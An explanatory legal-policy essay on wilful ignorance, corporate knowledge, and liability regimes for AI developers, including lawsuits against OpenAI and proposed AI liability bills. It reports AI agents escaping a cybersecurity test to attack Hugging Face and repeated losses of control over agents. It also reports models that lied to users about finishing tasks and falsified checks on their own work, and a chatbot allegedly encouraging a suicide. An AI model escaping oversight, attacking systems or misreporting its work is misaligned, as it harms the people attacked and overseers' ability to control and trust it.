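The supervisor and the plant manager are guilty. The production manager is not, despite deliberately avoiding the truth, because he or she did not think that the solvent was probably there. This gap is serious because people often have most to gain from ignorance when a danger seems unlikely. In the earlier testing example, ignorance saved the firm money only when the chance of danger was below 30%, which is hard to call a high probability.

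The regional director would count as knowing under the *Model Penal Code*, which doesn't require a defendant to have tried to avoid the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court required active efforts to avoid it, and merely not asking may not qualify. Before 2011, though, at least one federal appeals court had treated an intentional failure to investigate as enough.

The vice-president is the least likely of the five to be convicted, despite perhaps having done the most to keep the company ignorant. If the vice-president had limited the plants' reports to avoid hearing about pollution, a prosecutor could call that a deliberate step. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the vice-president believed this solvent was probably in this river, and a general suspicion that factories sometimes pollute would not be enough. Parameswaran's model of wilful blindness covers anyone who chooses not to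 investigate, but courts convict far fewer people.

A civil court that applied constructive knowledge could still ask whether a reasonable vice-president would have wanted safety reports. If an AI bill made liability depend on knowledge or recklessness and did not include constructive knowledge, the same people would escape liability.

### What a company knows

The five managers work for one company. If a prosecutor charges the company itself, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, distinguishes two main approaches. Under the identification doctrine, traditionally used in Britain, the court attributes to the company what its most senior decision-makers know. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the court can add together what different employees know.

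The identification doctrine rewards directors who stay far from the work. In 1987 a British ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea. A judge stopped the manslaughter trial of the ferry company in 1990 because the prosecution could not show that anyone senior enough to represent the company was guilty.

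American courts also hold companies responsible for what ordinary employees know and do at work, and a well-known case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), extended this to knowledge divided among employees. A customer of the bank repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report the total to the government but did not. An appeals court upheld 31 convictions and approved an instruction to the jury to combine what different employees knew, so the bank counted as knowing both facts if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule.

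Pooling employees' knowledge removes the advantage a company gets from keeping departments apart. A court could combine what General Motors' engineers knew about stalling cars with what other employees presumably knew about how the airbags got their power. But pooling cannot supply a fact that no employee learned. It can also turn an honest failure to communicate into a knowing offence. For that reason, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2010 to combine the knowledge of innocent employees to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

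Perrier suggests measuring a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it can find a fact, now that AI systems can search millions of internal documents. The proposed score is (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time). A company would count as knowing the fact if its best available search scores above a threshold that depends on what is at stake. With a reference time of one hour, a one-minute search that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.89. A 160-hour archive search with the same error rate scores less than 0.01.

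Perrier adds that skipping an easy search might count as wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech* it usually wouldn't, because a defendant who suspects nothing has no belief to avoid confirming. Skipping the search fits constructive knowledge better, since the easier a search is, the more reasonable it is to expect one. The score could also give companies a new reason to stay ignorant. A company with bad search tools would be treated as knowing less than a company with good ones, unless courts also asked whether it should have bought better tools.

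### Managers and directors who never asked

American law can hold managers guilty of some offences even if they didn't know about the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug law. The prosecution had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. He could have argued in his defence that he was powerless to prevent it.

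Park was not ignorant, since the inspectors had written to him about the warehouse. He was fined only $250, but people have since gone to prison under the same rule. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that caused a national salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty, although the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

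Under this rule, the vice-president in the table would gain nothing by receiving only figures on output and costs. Managers can be liable even if nobody reported contaminated food to them, and a report would give them the chance to stop the offence. But a manager could face a year in prison for a danger that someone else hid, and the main protection against this is that prosecutors seldom use the rule.

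Company directors have a weaker duty to find out what is going on. In the *Caremark* case (1996), a Delaware judge said that directors could be liable to their own company if they completely failed to set up a reasonable reporting system. Shareholders rarely won such cases, because they had to prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a lawsuit continue against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, after listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015. According to the lawsuit, managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

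A director of a food company can therefore no longer avoid the subject of food safety without risking liability. But the duty doesn't require the reporting system to work well, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people who ate the ice cream.

### When a company pays for catching its own employees

Even when a company is automatically liable for its employees' crimes, its managers may not want to look for them. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor and economist, explained why in "The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability" (1994). Audits and internal investigations discourage employees from breaking the law, but they also produce evidence of the crimes that still happen. If the authorities are likely to get that evidence, a company that polices its employees may pay more in fines than one that doesn't.

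Suppose employees commit ten crimes a year, each causing $200,000 of harm. The authorities detect one in five and fine the company $1 million each time, so it pays $2 million a year on average, which equals the harm done. An audit team that costs $200,000 a year would prevent two of the crimes but lead the authorities to half of the other eight. The company does not hire the team because its average fines would double to $4 million, even though the team would prevent $400,000 of harm, twice what it costs.

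The company pays here whether or not its managers knew, so a knowledge requirement isn't causing the problem. As with the untested solvent, strict liability gives a company a reason to look for risks only if looking doesn't make it much more likely to have to pay.

Adjusting the fine can solve this. If the authorities charged $400,000 per detected crime to companies that audited their employees and handed over the evidence, the company in the example would pay $1.6 million in fines and $200,000 for the team. The total of $1.8 million is less than the $2 million it pays without a team. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later developed this idea into a general case for reducing penalties for companies that police themselves.

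The federal sentencing guidelines have offered such reductions since 1991, for effective compliance programmes and for reporting crimes. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades had received a reduction for their compliance programme. A good programme may still help a company avoid prosecution altogether, but a manager deciding whether to pay for an audit can't count on a lower fine.

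### Whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts have traditionally justified the wilful blindness doctrine by saying that people who avoid the truth are as blameworthy as people who know it. Justice Anthony Kennedy rejected this in *Global-Tech*, the fryer case, as he had 35 years earlier as an appeals judge in *Jewell*. He wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a law by analogy. He gave the example of two defence lawyers whose clients lie in court, one who knows about the lie and one who has avoided finding out. It isn't obvious that the second lawyer is as bad as the first, and a lawyer may have good reasons not to press a client for the truth.

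The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch takes a position between these two in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), arguing that only some wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. In his view, people have a duty to inform themselves before they do something that might hurt others, and some breaches of that duty are more serious than others. A plant manager who cancels a cheap test so that nobody can blame the company shows about as much disregard for people downstream as one who has read the result. Someone who stays ignorant out of fear, or to protect a client's confidence, may show less. On this view, the law should punish the first kind of ignorance as knowledge and treat the second more leniently, so a court must find out why the defendant did not look.

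Kennedy also argued that even if wilful blindness deserved the same punishment as knowledge, this would be irrelevant to patent law, whose purpose is to encourage invention. The other justices replied that protecting companies that take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of patents does not encourage invention. Their reply seems stronger for safety rules, because a rule meant to prevent injuries works badly if people can avoid it by refusing to learn who might get hurt, regardless of how blameworthy they are.

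Defenders of knowledge requirements argue that heavy penalties for honest mistakes frighten people out of useful activities, and they also stress fairness. Joe Morissette, a scrap dealer in Michigan, collected rusting bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them for $84, thinking the government had abandoned them. A court convicted him of stealing government property, but in 1952 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he intended to steal.

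A related argument is that people need fair notice of what the law forbids. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on criminal penalties in federal regulations, which fill more than 175,000 pages. The order described strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. It said prosecution was most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what the rules require and choose not to comply. It does not cover immigration enforcement or national security.

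The argument about notice concerns ignorance of the law, while a company that skips a safety test is avoiding facts about its own product. A large manufacturer can pay lawyers to read the regulations, and it usually knows more about its product than anyone else. The fairness argument is therefore much stronger for a scrap dealer facing prison than for a company facing a bill for the harm it caused. The order partly reflects this difference, since it favours civil enforcement over criminal charges. A legal system could require knowledge for prison sentences but not for compensation from companies.

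### Experiments on people who choose not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) tested whether people avoid facts that would make them feel obliged to be generous. They first asked participants to choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 each. Of the 19 people who made this choice, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

In another version, participants knew that one option would give them $6 and the other $5, but not what each would give the stranger. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for the stranger too. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Fourteen of the 32 participants (44%) didn't click. When the payments were the same as in the first version, only 6 of 16 participants (38%) chose the equal split.

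These were small groups, but many researchers have since repeated the experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by choice* (2023). They found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid this information, generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. The share who avoided it varied widely between experiments, and some people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

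These figures also bear on Sarch's question. If everyone who stayed ignorant chose selfishly, and everyone else behaved as they would have anyway, roughly two in five of the ignorant (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous had they known. The rest would have chosen selfishly either way. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that only some people who avoid the truth are as bad as those who knowingly choose selfishly.

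Nobody in the experiments could be sued, so legal rules can't be the only reason people avoid unwelcome facts. Some managers might be just as reluctant to ask about risks even if the law stopped rewarding ignorance. But the participants were deciding alone about a few dollars, while a manager has colleagues, lawyers and a budget to consider, and may decide not to run a study for reasons that have nothing to do with conscience.

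The most useful finding for companies may be that some people who wouldn't click a button to get bad news still act on it when they receive it automatically. A rule requiring that managers and directors receive safety reports on a fixed schedule, which Blue Bell's board lacked, doesn't depend on anyone choosing to look.

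## Suing AI developers: strict liability, negligence and the incentive to test

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can hardly avoid learning about their products, because they test each model before release and record what people type into it and what it does. People suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now use such information to argue that the company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. Most of these cases are at an early stage, so their claims are still allegations.

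### What OpenAI allegedly knew

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his family allege that the chatbot encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. According to the complaint, as Ramakrishnan summarises it, this left one week for safety evaluation that had been planned to take months, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for harmful behaviour.

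OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also said that Adam already had a mental illness, which matters because the family must prove that the chatbot caused his death. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a year later OpenAI still faced several lawsuits over suicides, delusions and violent crimes. The Raines' case seemed to be among them.

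Both sides rely on the testing. OpenAI needs its results to show that it took reasonable care, so a developer that skipped testing would have a weaker defence. Staff's alleged objections are more dangerous to the company. As in the Pinto case, punitive damages may depend on whether the company knowingly ignored a danger, and a safety researcher's written warning is good evidence that it did. Other developers might conclude that they should test more but put fewer disagreements in writing.

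The lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada depend even more on what OpenAI's monitoring found. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors suing in California say OpenAI knew from her ChatGPT messages that she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that staff flagged the messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Other plaintiffs say OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the recommendation, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

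In September 2026 OpenAI argued that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A federal judge then refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

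People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In the *Tarasoff* case (1976), California's highest court made an exception for psychotherapists when they recognised a danger or should have recognised it. The state legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats that a patient has communicated against an identifiable person. OpenAI says it has no such duty.

If courts required AI companies to report only the threats their staff had read, a company could avoid the duty by reading less. Courts could prevent this by extending the duty to threats that reasonable monitoring would have found, but they would then have to decide how closely a company should read its users' private conversations.

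In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. He says that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight and ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer has.

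According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. California can cite the larger number only because OpenAI noticed the incidents and told investigators about them. A developer that watched its agents less closely would have had fewer incidents to admit. But the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments properly, so watching less closely would have carried legal risk too.

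California wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each organisation, the total would be only $400,000. Misleading statements could cost much more, because California courts can count each one as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson ended up owing the state $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh. A developer can reduce that risk by describing its safeguards accurately, but also by saying less about them.

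### The case for making developers pay regardless of fault

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state also wants OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to pay personally for what its attorney general calls "reckless and willful conduct". Lawyers often plead several liability rules when they don't know which one a court will apply. Only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI models, and law professors disagree about whether that should change.

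Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law, wants developers to pay for the harm their systems do even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he says current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because punitive damages are too hard to get.

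Part of the appeal of liability is that the government would not have to know how dangerous AI is. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has to estimate the risk itself, and it knows more about its models than any regulator. An article on the blog of LawAI, a research institute, makes this argument in reply to a critic who doubts that governments have enough expertise.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence but wants courts to adapt it to AI. Like Weil, he thinks developers should pay damages in many cases, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide. They disagree about harms that no known precaution prevents, about the benefits of AI to people other than its makers, and about how hard it is to prove carelessness.

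### Harms that no known precaution prevents

Nobody fully understands why AI models behave as they do, so a model may do something dangerous that its developer could neither predict nor prevent. Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with such cases. A court asks which precaution the developer should have taken. If none existed, the developer wasn't careless and the victim gets no compensation.

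Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In 1951, a British judge similarly said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where they can't play without creating a substantial risk. A developer that told a jury it had no way of making its model safer would invite the jury to ask why it released the model at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence.

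This is a good answer when a model does more harm than good, but not when the release was reasonable despite the risk. If a model brings $10 billion of benefits and causes $1 billion of harm that no existing precaution could prevent, releasing it is not negligent, so the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would bear the loss and could gain up to $1 billion by inventing a precaution, whereas under negligence it gains little from such research. Weil has the better argument here, as long as victims can prove what caused the harm.

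### Benefits that developers don't get paid for

Strict liability can also make a developer too cautious. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that can answer detailed questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Say these answers bring in $1 million of extra subscriptions, give users another $20 million of benefits that they don't pay for, and lead to $5 million of harm when a few people misuse them. Society gains $16 million overall, but a strictly liable developer loses $4 million, so it makes the chatbot refuse to answer. Under negligence, a court could find that answering was reasonable, and the developer would keep its $1 million.

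Weil proposes that the government subsidise AI that benefits other people, which Shavell also recommends for useful but risky activities. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would still save $4 million by refusing to answer and would collect the subsidy anyway. The government would have to pay for those particular answers and for thousands of other kinds, and no agency knows enough to do that.

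The objection is weaker for services that customers pay for. If every developer had to pay for such harm, each could raise its prices, and most users who valued the answers would keep paying. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for free services and for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run and alter it. Security researchers may use such a model to protect millions of computers without paying its developer anything.

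A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for especially dangerous abilities, such as designing a new virus. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An AI system that attacks a power grid on its own would surely qualify, but one that finds flaws in software, whether complicated or simple, is harder to classify. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to compare risks with benefits, as negligence law already does. The rule would also fit poorly with existing law, because courts seldom impose this kind of strict liability on activities that have become common, or on sellers of dangerous things rather than their users.

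### Proving that the developer was careless

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the carelessness itself caused the injury. If a developer skipped a month of testing and its model later gave someone dangerous advice, the victim has to show that the extra month would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody can trace a bad answer back through a model's inner workings.

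According to Ramakrishnan, courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole group of deserving victims. If a company fails to warn people about a danger, for instance, many courts presume that they would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, reasoning that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

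Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine for proving carelessness. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a suicide or agreeing with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, the jury could infer negligence from that alone. Victims would not have to hire an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. This would help because most experts work for AI companies, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models.

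A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Without records of its safety tests, it would have little evidence to show the jury. Developers would therefore have more reason to test than under ordinary negligence, which gives them only a weak incentive because the victim must prove that the developer was careless.

Some courts may reach a similar result by treating chatbots as products. A federal court in Florida did so in 2025, in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The company and Google agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Product liability might not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't sold or released the agents that attacked it, but negligence covers internal experiments as well as sales.

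Negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might get nothing, even if the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their models don't do anything that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it.

### Why liability may discourage testing

Although Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, he thinks any kind of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate. Test results can help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. The results can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages more likely. Wagner made a similar argument about toxic chemicals. Drug and car makers face liability too, but they also answer to regulators who can order tests or recalls. American AI developers face far less supervision,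 and they employ most of the people who could discover the risks.

Strict liability removes one reason for a developer to stay ignorant of risks, because victims get compensation whatever the developer knew. But evidence that the developer knew of a risk can still lead to punitive damages, and in practice may persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering.

At the same time, strict liability makes evidence about causation more costly for the developer. Suppose criminals have done $100 million of damage, perhaps with a developer's model. The victims have a 20% chance of proving that the model was responsible, and an internal study would raise this to 80%. Under strict liability, the study would raise the developer's expected payment from $20 million to $80 million. Under negligence, if the court were equally likely to find the developer careful or careless, the study would raise the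 expected payment only from $10 million to $40 million.

The study might also help convince the court that the developer was careful. If it cut the chance of the court finding the developer careless from 50% to 25%, the developer would expect to pay $20 million with the study, which is still more than the $10 million without it. But that difference is only a sixth of the difference under strict liability.

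These figures cover only past damage, so they omit what the developer might save if the study found a cheap way to prevent future harm.

Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to the way a developer releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers has a log of what users did, but if it publishes the weights, nobody may ever learn which model an attacker used. Suppose that keeping the model on its own computers leads to $100 million of expected harm and victims can prove the cause of 80% of it, while publishing the weights leads to $150 million and victims can prove the cause of only 20%. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $80 million if it keeps the model and $30 million if it publishes it, so it chooses the more dangerous option. Under negligence, a court might decide that publishing the model was negligent and keeping it was not. The developer would then pay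 nothing if it kept the model, but would still expect to pay $30 million if it published it.

Weil's approach to punitive damages partly answers this criticism. He would allow them even when nobody at the company acted recklessly or maliciously. If they depended on how dangerous the system was and not on what the developer knew, a bad test result would not in itself increase them. In the earlier testing example, tripling damages for every firm left the incentive to test intact, while tripling them only for firms that knew of the danger did not.

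Under Weil's proposal, a court would still have to estimate how dangerous the system was, and much of the evidence would come from the developer's own tests. If the developer had run none, the system might look less dangerous than it was. The court could avoid this by assuming the worst about risks the developer chose not to study, as in Parameswaran's version of wilful blindness. The proposal also doesn't address evidence of causation, which is where developers gain most from ignorance under strict liability.

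How much this matters depends on the type of harm. In cases like the Raines', the conversations may show what the chatbot said, so the developer cannot hide the link by declining to study it. An anonymous hacker or terrorist is unlikely to reveal which model helped, so the developer's logs and studies may be the only evidence.

### What developers publish anyway

Developers announce that their models are dangerous, which they presumably would not do if fear of lawsuits decided their behaviour. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices make known biological weapons, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models could. Anthropic held back a model in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Several companies told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that their models had lied to users about completing tasks and falsified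 checks on their own work.

A plaintiff could use any of these statements to show that a developer knew of a danger. Developers still have strong reasons to make them. They need to know what their models can do in order to sell them and prevent misuse. A warning suggests that a product is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Disclosing a risk also looks much better in court than hiding it.

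*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, argues that documenting safety work can make developers safer and save them money. A voluntary standard, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, can influence a negligence verdict, so a developer that can show it followed the framework has a better defence.

Liability hasn't stopped developers from testing, but it may influence which tests they choose and how they write up the results. Published reports mostly concern what a model could do if misused, which does not prove that the model has injured anybody. A study of how many users became more suicidal after talking to a chatbot would be much more useful to plaintiffs. California claims that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents. If that is true, it suggests that published findings can be a small part of what a company knows. Nobody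 seems to have measured whether developers facing more liability test less.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Some AI accidents could cost more than any company can pay. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The developer can reduce the risk by choosing one of three sets of safety measures. The last two columns follow from these figures:

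| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive measures. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so each percentage point of risk costs it $50 million instead of $2 billion. Under strict liability it therefore chooses the basic measures.

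Under negligence, the developer's choice depends on how much care courts require. If courts require the advanced measures, the developer complies, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing rather than expect to pay $60 million with the basic measures. If courts require the comprehensive measures, complying costs $200 million, so the developer does better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

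Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive measures, but these numbers support that claim only for the advanced measures. Learned Hand's test requires the comprehensive measures, since the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. Yet with these numbers, the developer would adopt only the basic measures if a court applied the test correctly, though it would adopt the advanced ones if the court required no more than that.

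The advantage of negligence also depends on how predictable courts are. If a developer that took the advanced measures still had a 50% chance of being found negligent, it would expect to pay $62.5 million, slightly more than with the basic measures. It would choose the advanced measures only if that chance were below 40%.

A richer developer would take more care under either rule. With more than $30 billion of assets, it would obey a negligence standard that required the comprehensive measures, and with more than $37.5 billion, strict liability alone would lead it to adopt them. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so a $200 billion disaster may be a greater problem with smaller developers. But Ramakrishnan also considers harms of $1 trillion and $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion of assets would lose everything in either case, so strict liability would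 give it no reason to prefer the smaller harm.

A more practical argument for a negligence rule is that it lets a company's lawyer tell managers that following the best safety practices may save the business if something goes badly wrong. Under strict liability, good practice makes a disaster less likely but doesn't protect the company from liability once one has happened.

Liability can increase risk after a disaster. A developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit years later may release its next model quickly, because only a huge success could save it and it has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would reduce this danger but not eliminate it, since the developer might still win its case and would not want to look reckless before the verdict.

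Weil proposes punitive damages to address harms too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would award them in smaller, related accidents that the developer can afford. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 50% chance of causing a minor accident of a similar kind. If courts would award $2 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would also be $1 billion, giving it a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

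This works only if minor accidents usually come before major ones, and if somebody can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance. It would also conflict with existing law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the minor accident did $10 million of harm, punitive damages of $2 billion would be 200 times the compensation.

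Weil has called for tort law to be the centrepiece of AI governance. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, gives tort law an important but secondary role and says that if society had to choose between the two, it should probably pick regulation. The insolvency example supports that view for the largest harms. A regulator could order the comprehensive measures and check on them before anything went wrong, though it would need to know which measures worked.

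### What insurers cover

Insurance could also solve the problem in principle. If the developer in the example had to insure the whole $200 billion, and the insurer could see which safety measures it used, a fair premium would be $2 billion with the basic measures and $200 million with the comprehensive ones. The developer would then spend the extra $190 million on safety to save $1.8 billion in premiums.

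No insurer sells that much cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.15% of the harm in the example. An executive at Aon, the insurance broker OpenAI used, said insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that build AI models.

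Some ordinary business insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims altogether. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) from general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so cover varies between policies. Specialist insurers do cover AI, but mainly for businesses that use it, for example if a customer-service chatbot gives wrong information.

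Losses are easier to insure when they usually affect one business at a time. A flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of people or companies at once, and the developer's insurer would have to pay all their claims together. Insurers of AI developers, like cyber insurers, also have few past claims to learn from.

A developer's knowledge of a risk can affect whether its insurance covers the harm. Liability policies commonly exclude claims over problems that the customer knew about before buying the policy and did not disclose. California also forbids insurers to pay for punitive damages or wilful wrongdoing. If a test reveals a danger, the developer could therefore have to pay for harm that its insurer would otherwise have covered.

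Insurers could reverse this incentive by requiring certain tests and agreeing in advance to keep covering the developer whatever the tests found, as long as it acted on the results. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's proposed rebate policy works in much the same way. The insurer would need experts who could tell a serious test from a superficial one, and many of them work for the developers.

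## Bills and laws on AI liability: what a victim must prove and what a developer gains by knowing

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration was relying on the threat of lawsuits, rather than new regulations, to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or who pays for harm when a business was using the developer's model.

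American hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. Weil fears that an agent could do something criminal by human standards without anybody being legally responsible, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more confident that state tort law could adapt. But at a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he too urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

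In mid-October 2026 the federal bills on AI liability were still proposals. They and the main state and European rules differ in what victims must prove, and in how they treat a developer that never looked for the danger:

| Proposal or law | Status | What the victim must prove | A developer that did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published July 2026 for legislatures to adopt | That a frontier model caused the catastrophe | Pays the same as one that tested |
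| CLAIM Act (US House) | Discussion draft, October 2026 | That the developer's AI agent caused the harm | Pays the same as one that tested |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Introduced September 2025 | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | May be careless for not testing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Announced September 2026 | No reasonable safeguards, and that the developer knew or should have known its agent could hack | Counts as knowing what it should have known |
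| Senate negotiators' duty of care | In negotiation, September 2026 | Not settled | Depends on whether the duty covers only known risks |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced 2026 | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published safety reports | May owe nothing |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Creates no new claim for victims | Risks a fine if it had promised to test |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | A defect that caused the injury, with some help from presumptions | Pays unless nobody could have discovered the defect |

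### Liability without proof of fault

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would not require victims of a catastrophe to prove negligence or a defect. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants the law to treat such cases like accidents with explosives. A developer could not argue in its defence that its AI model had acted unexpectedly, so it would gain nothing in court by failing to predict what the model would do.

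The institute argues that victims can't prove what went wrong inside a laboratory they can't see. That is a good reason not to make them prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. If an anonymous attacker used the model, the evidence that it caused the harm may also be inside the laboratory. The institute's summary of the bill lists nothing that would make causation easier to prove, so a developer would still have a reason not to investigate whether criminals had used its model.

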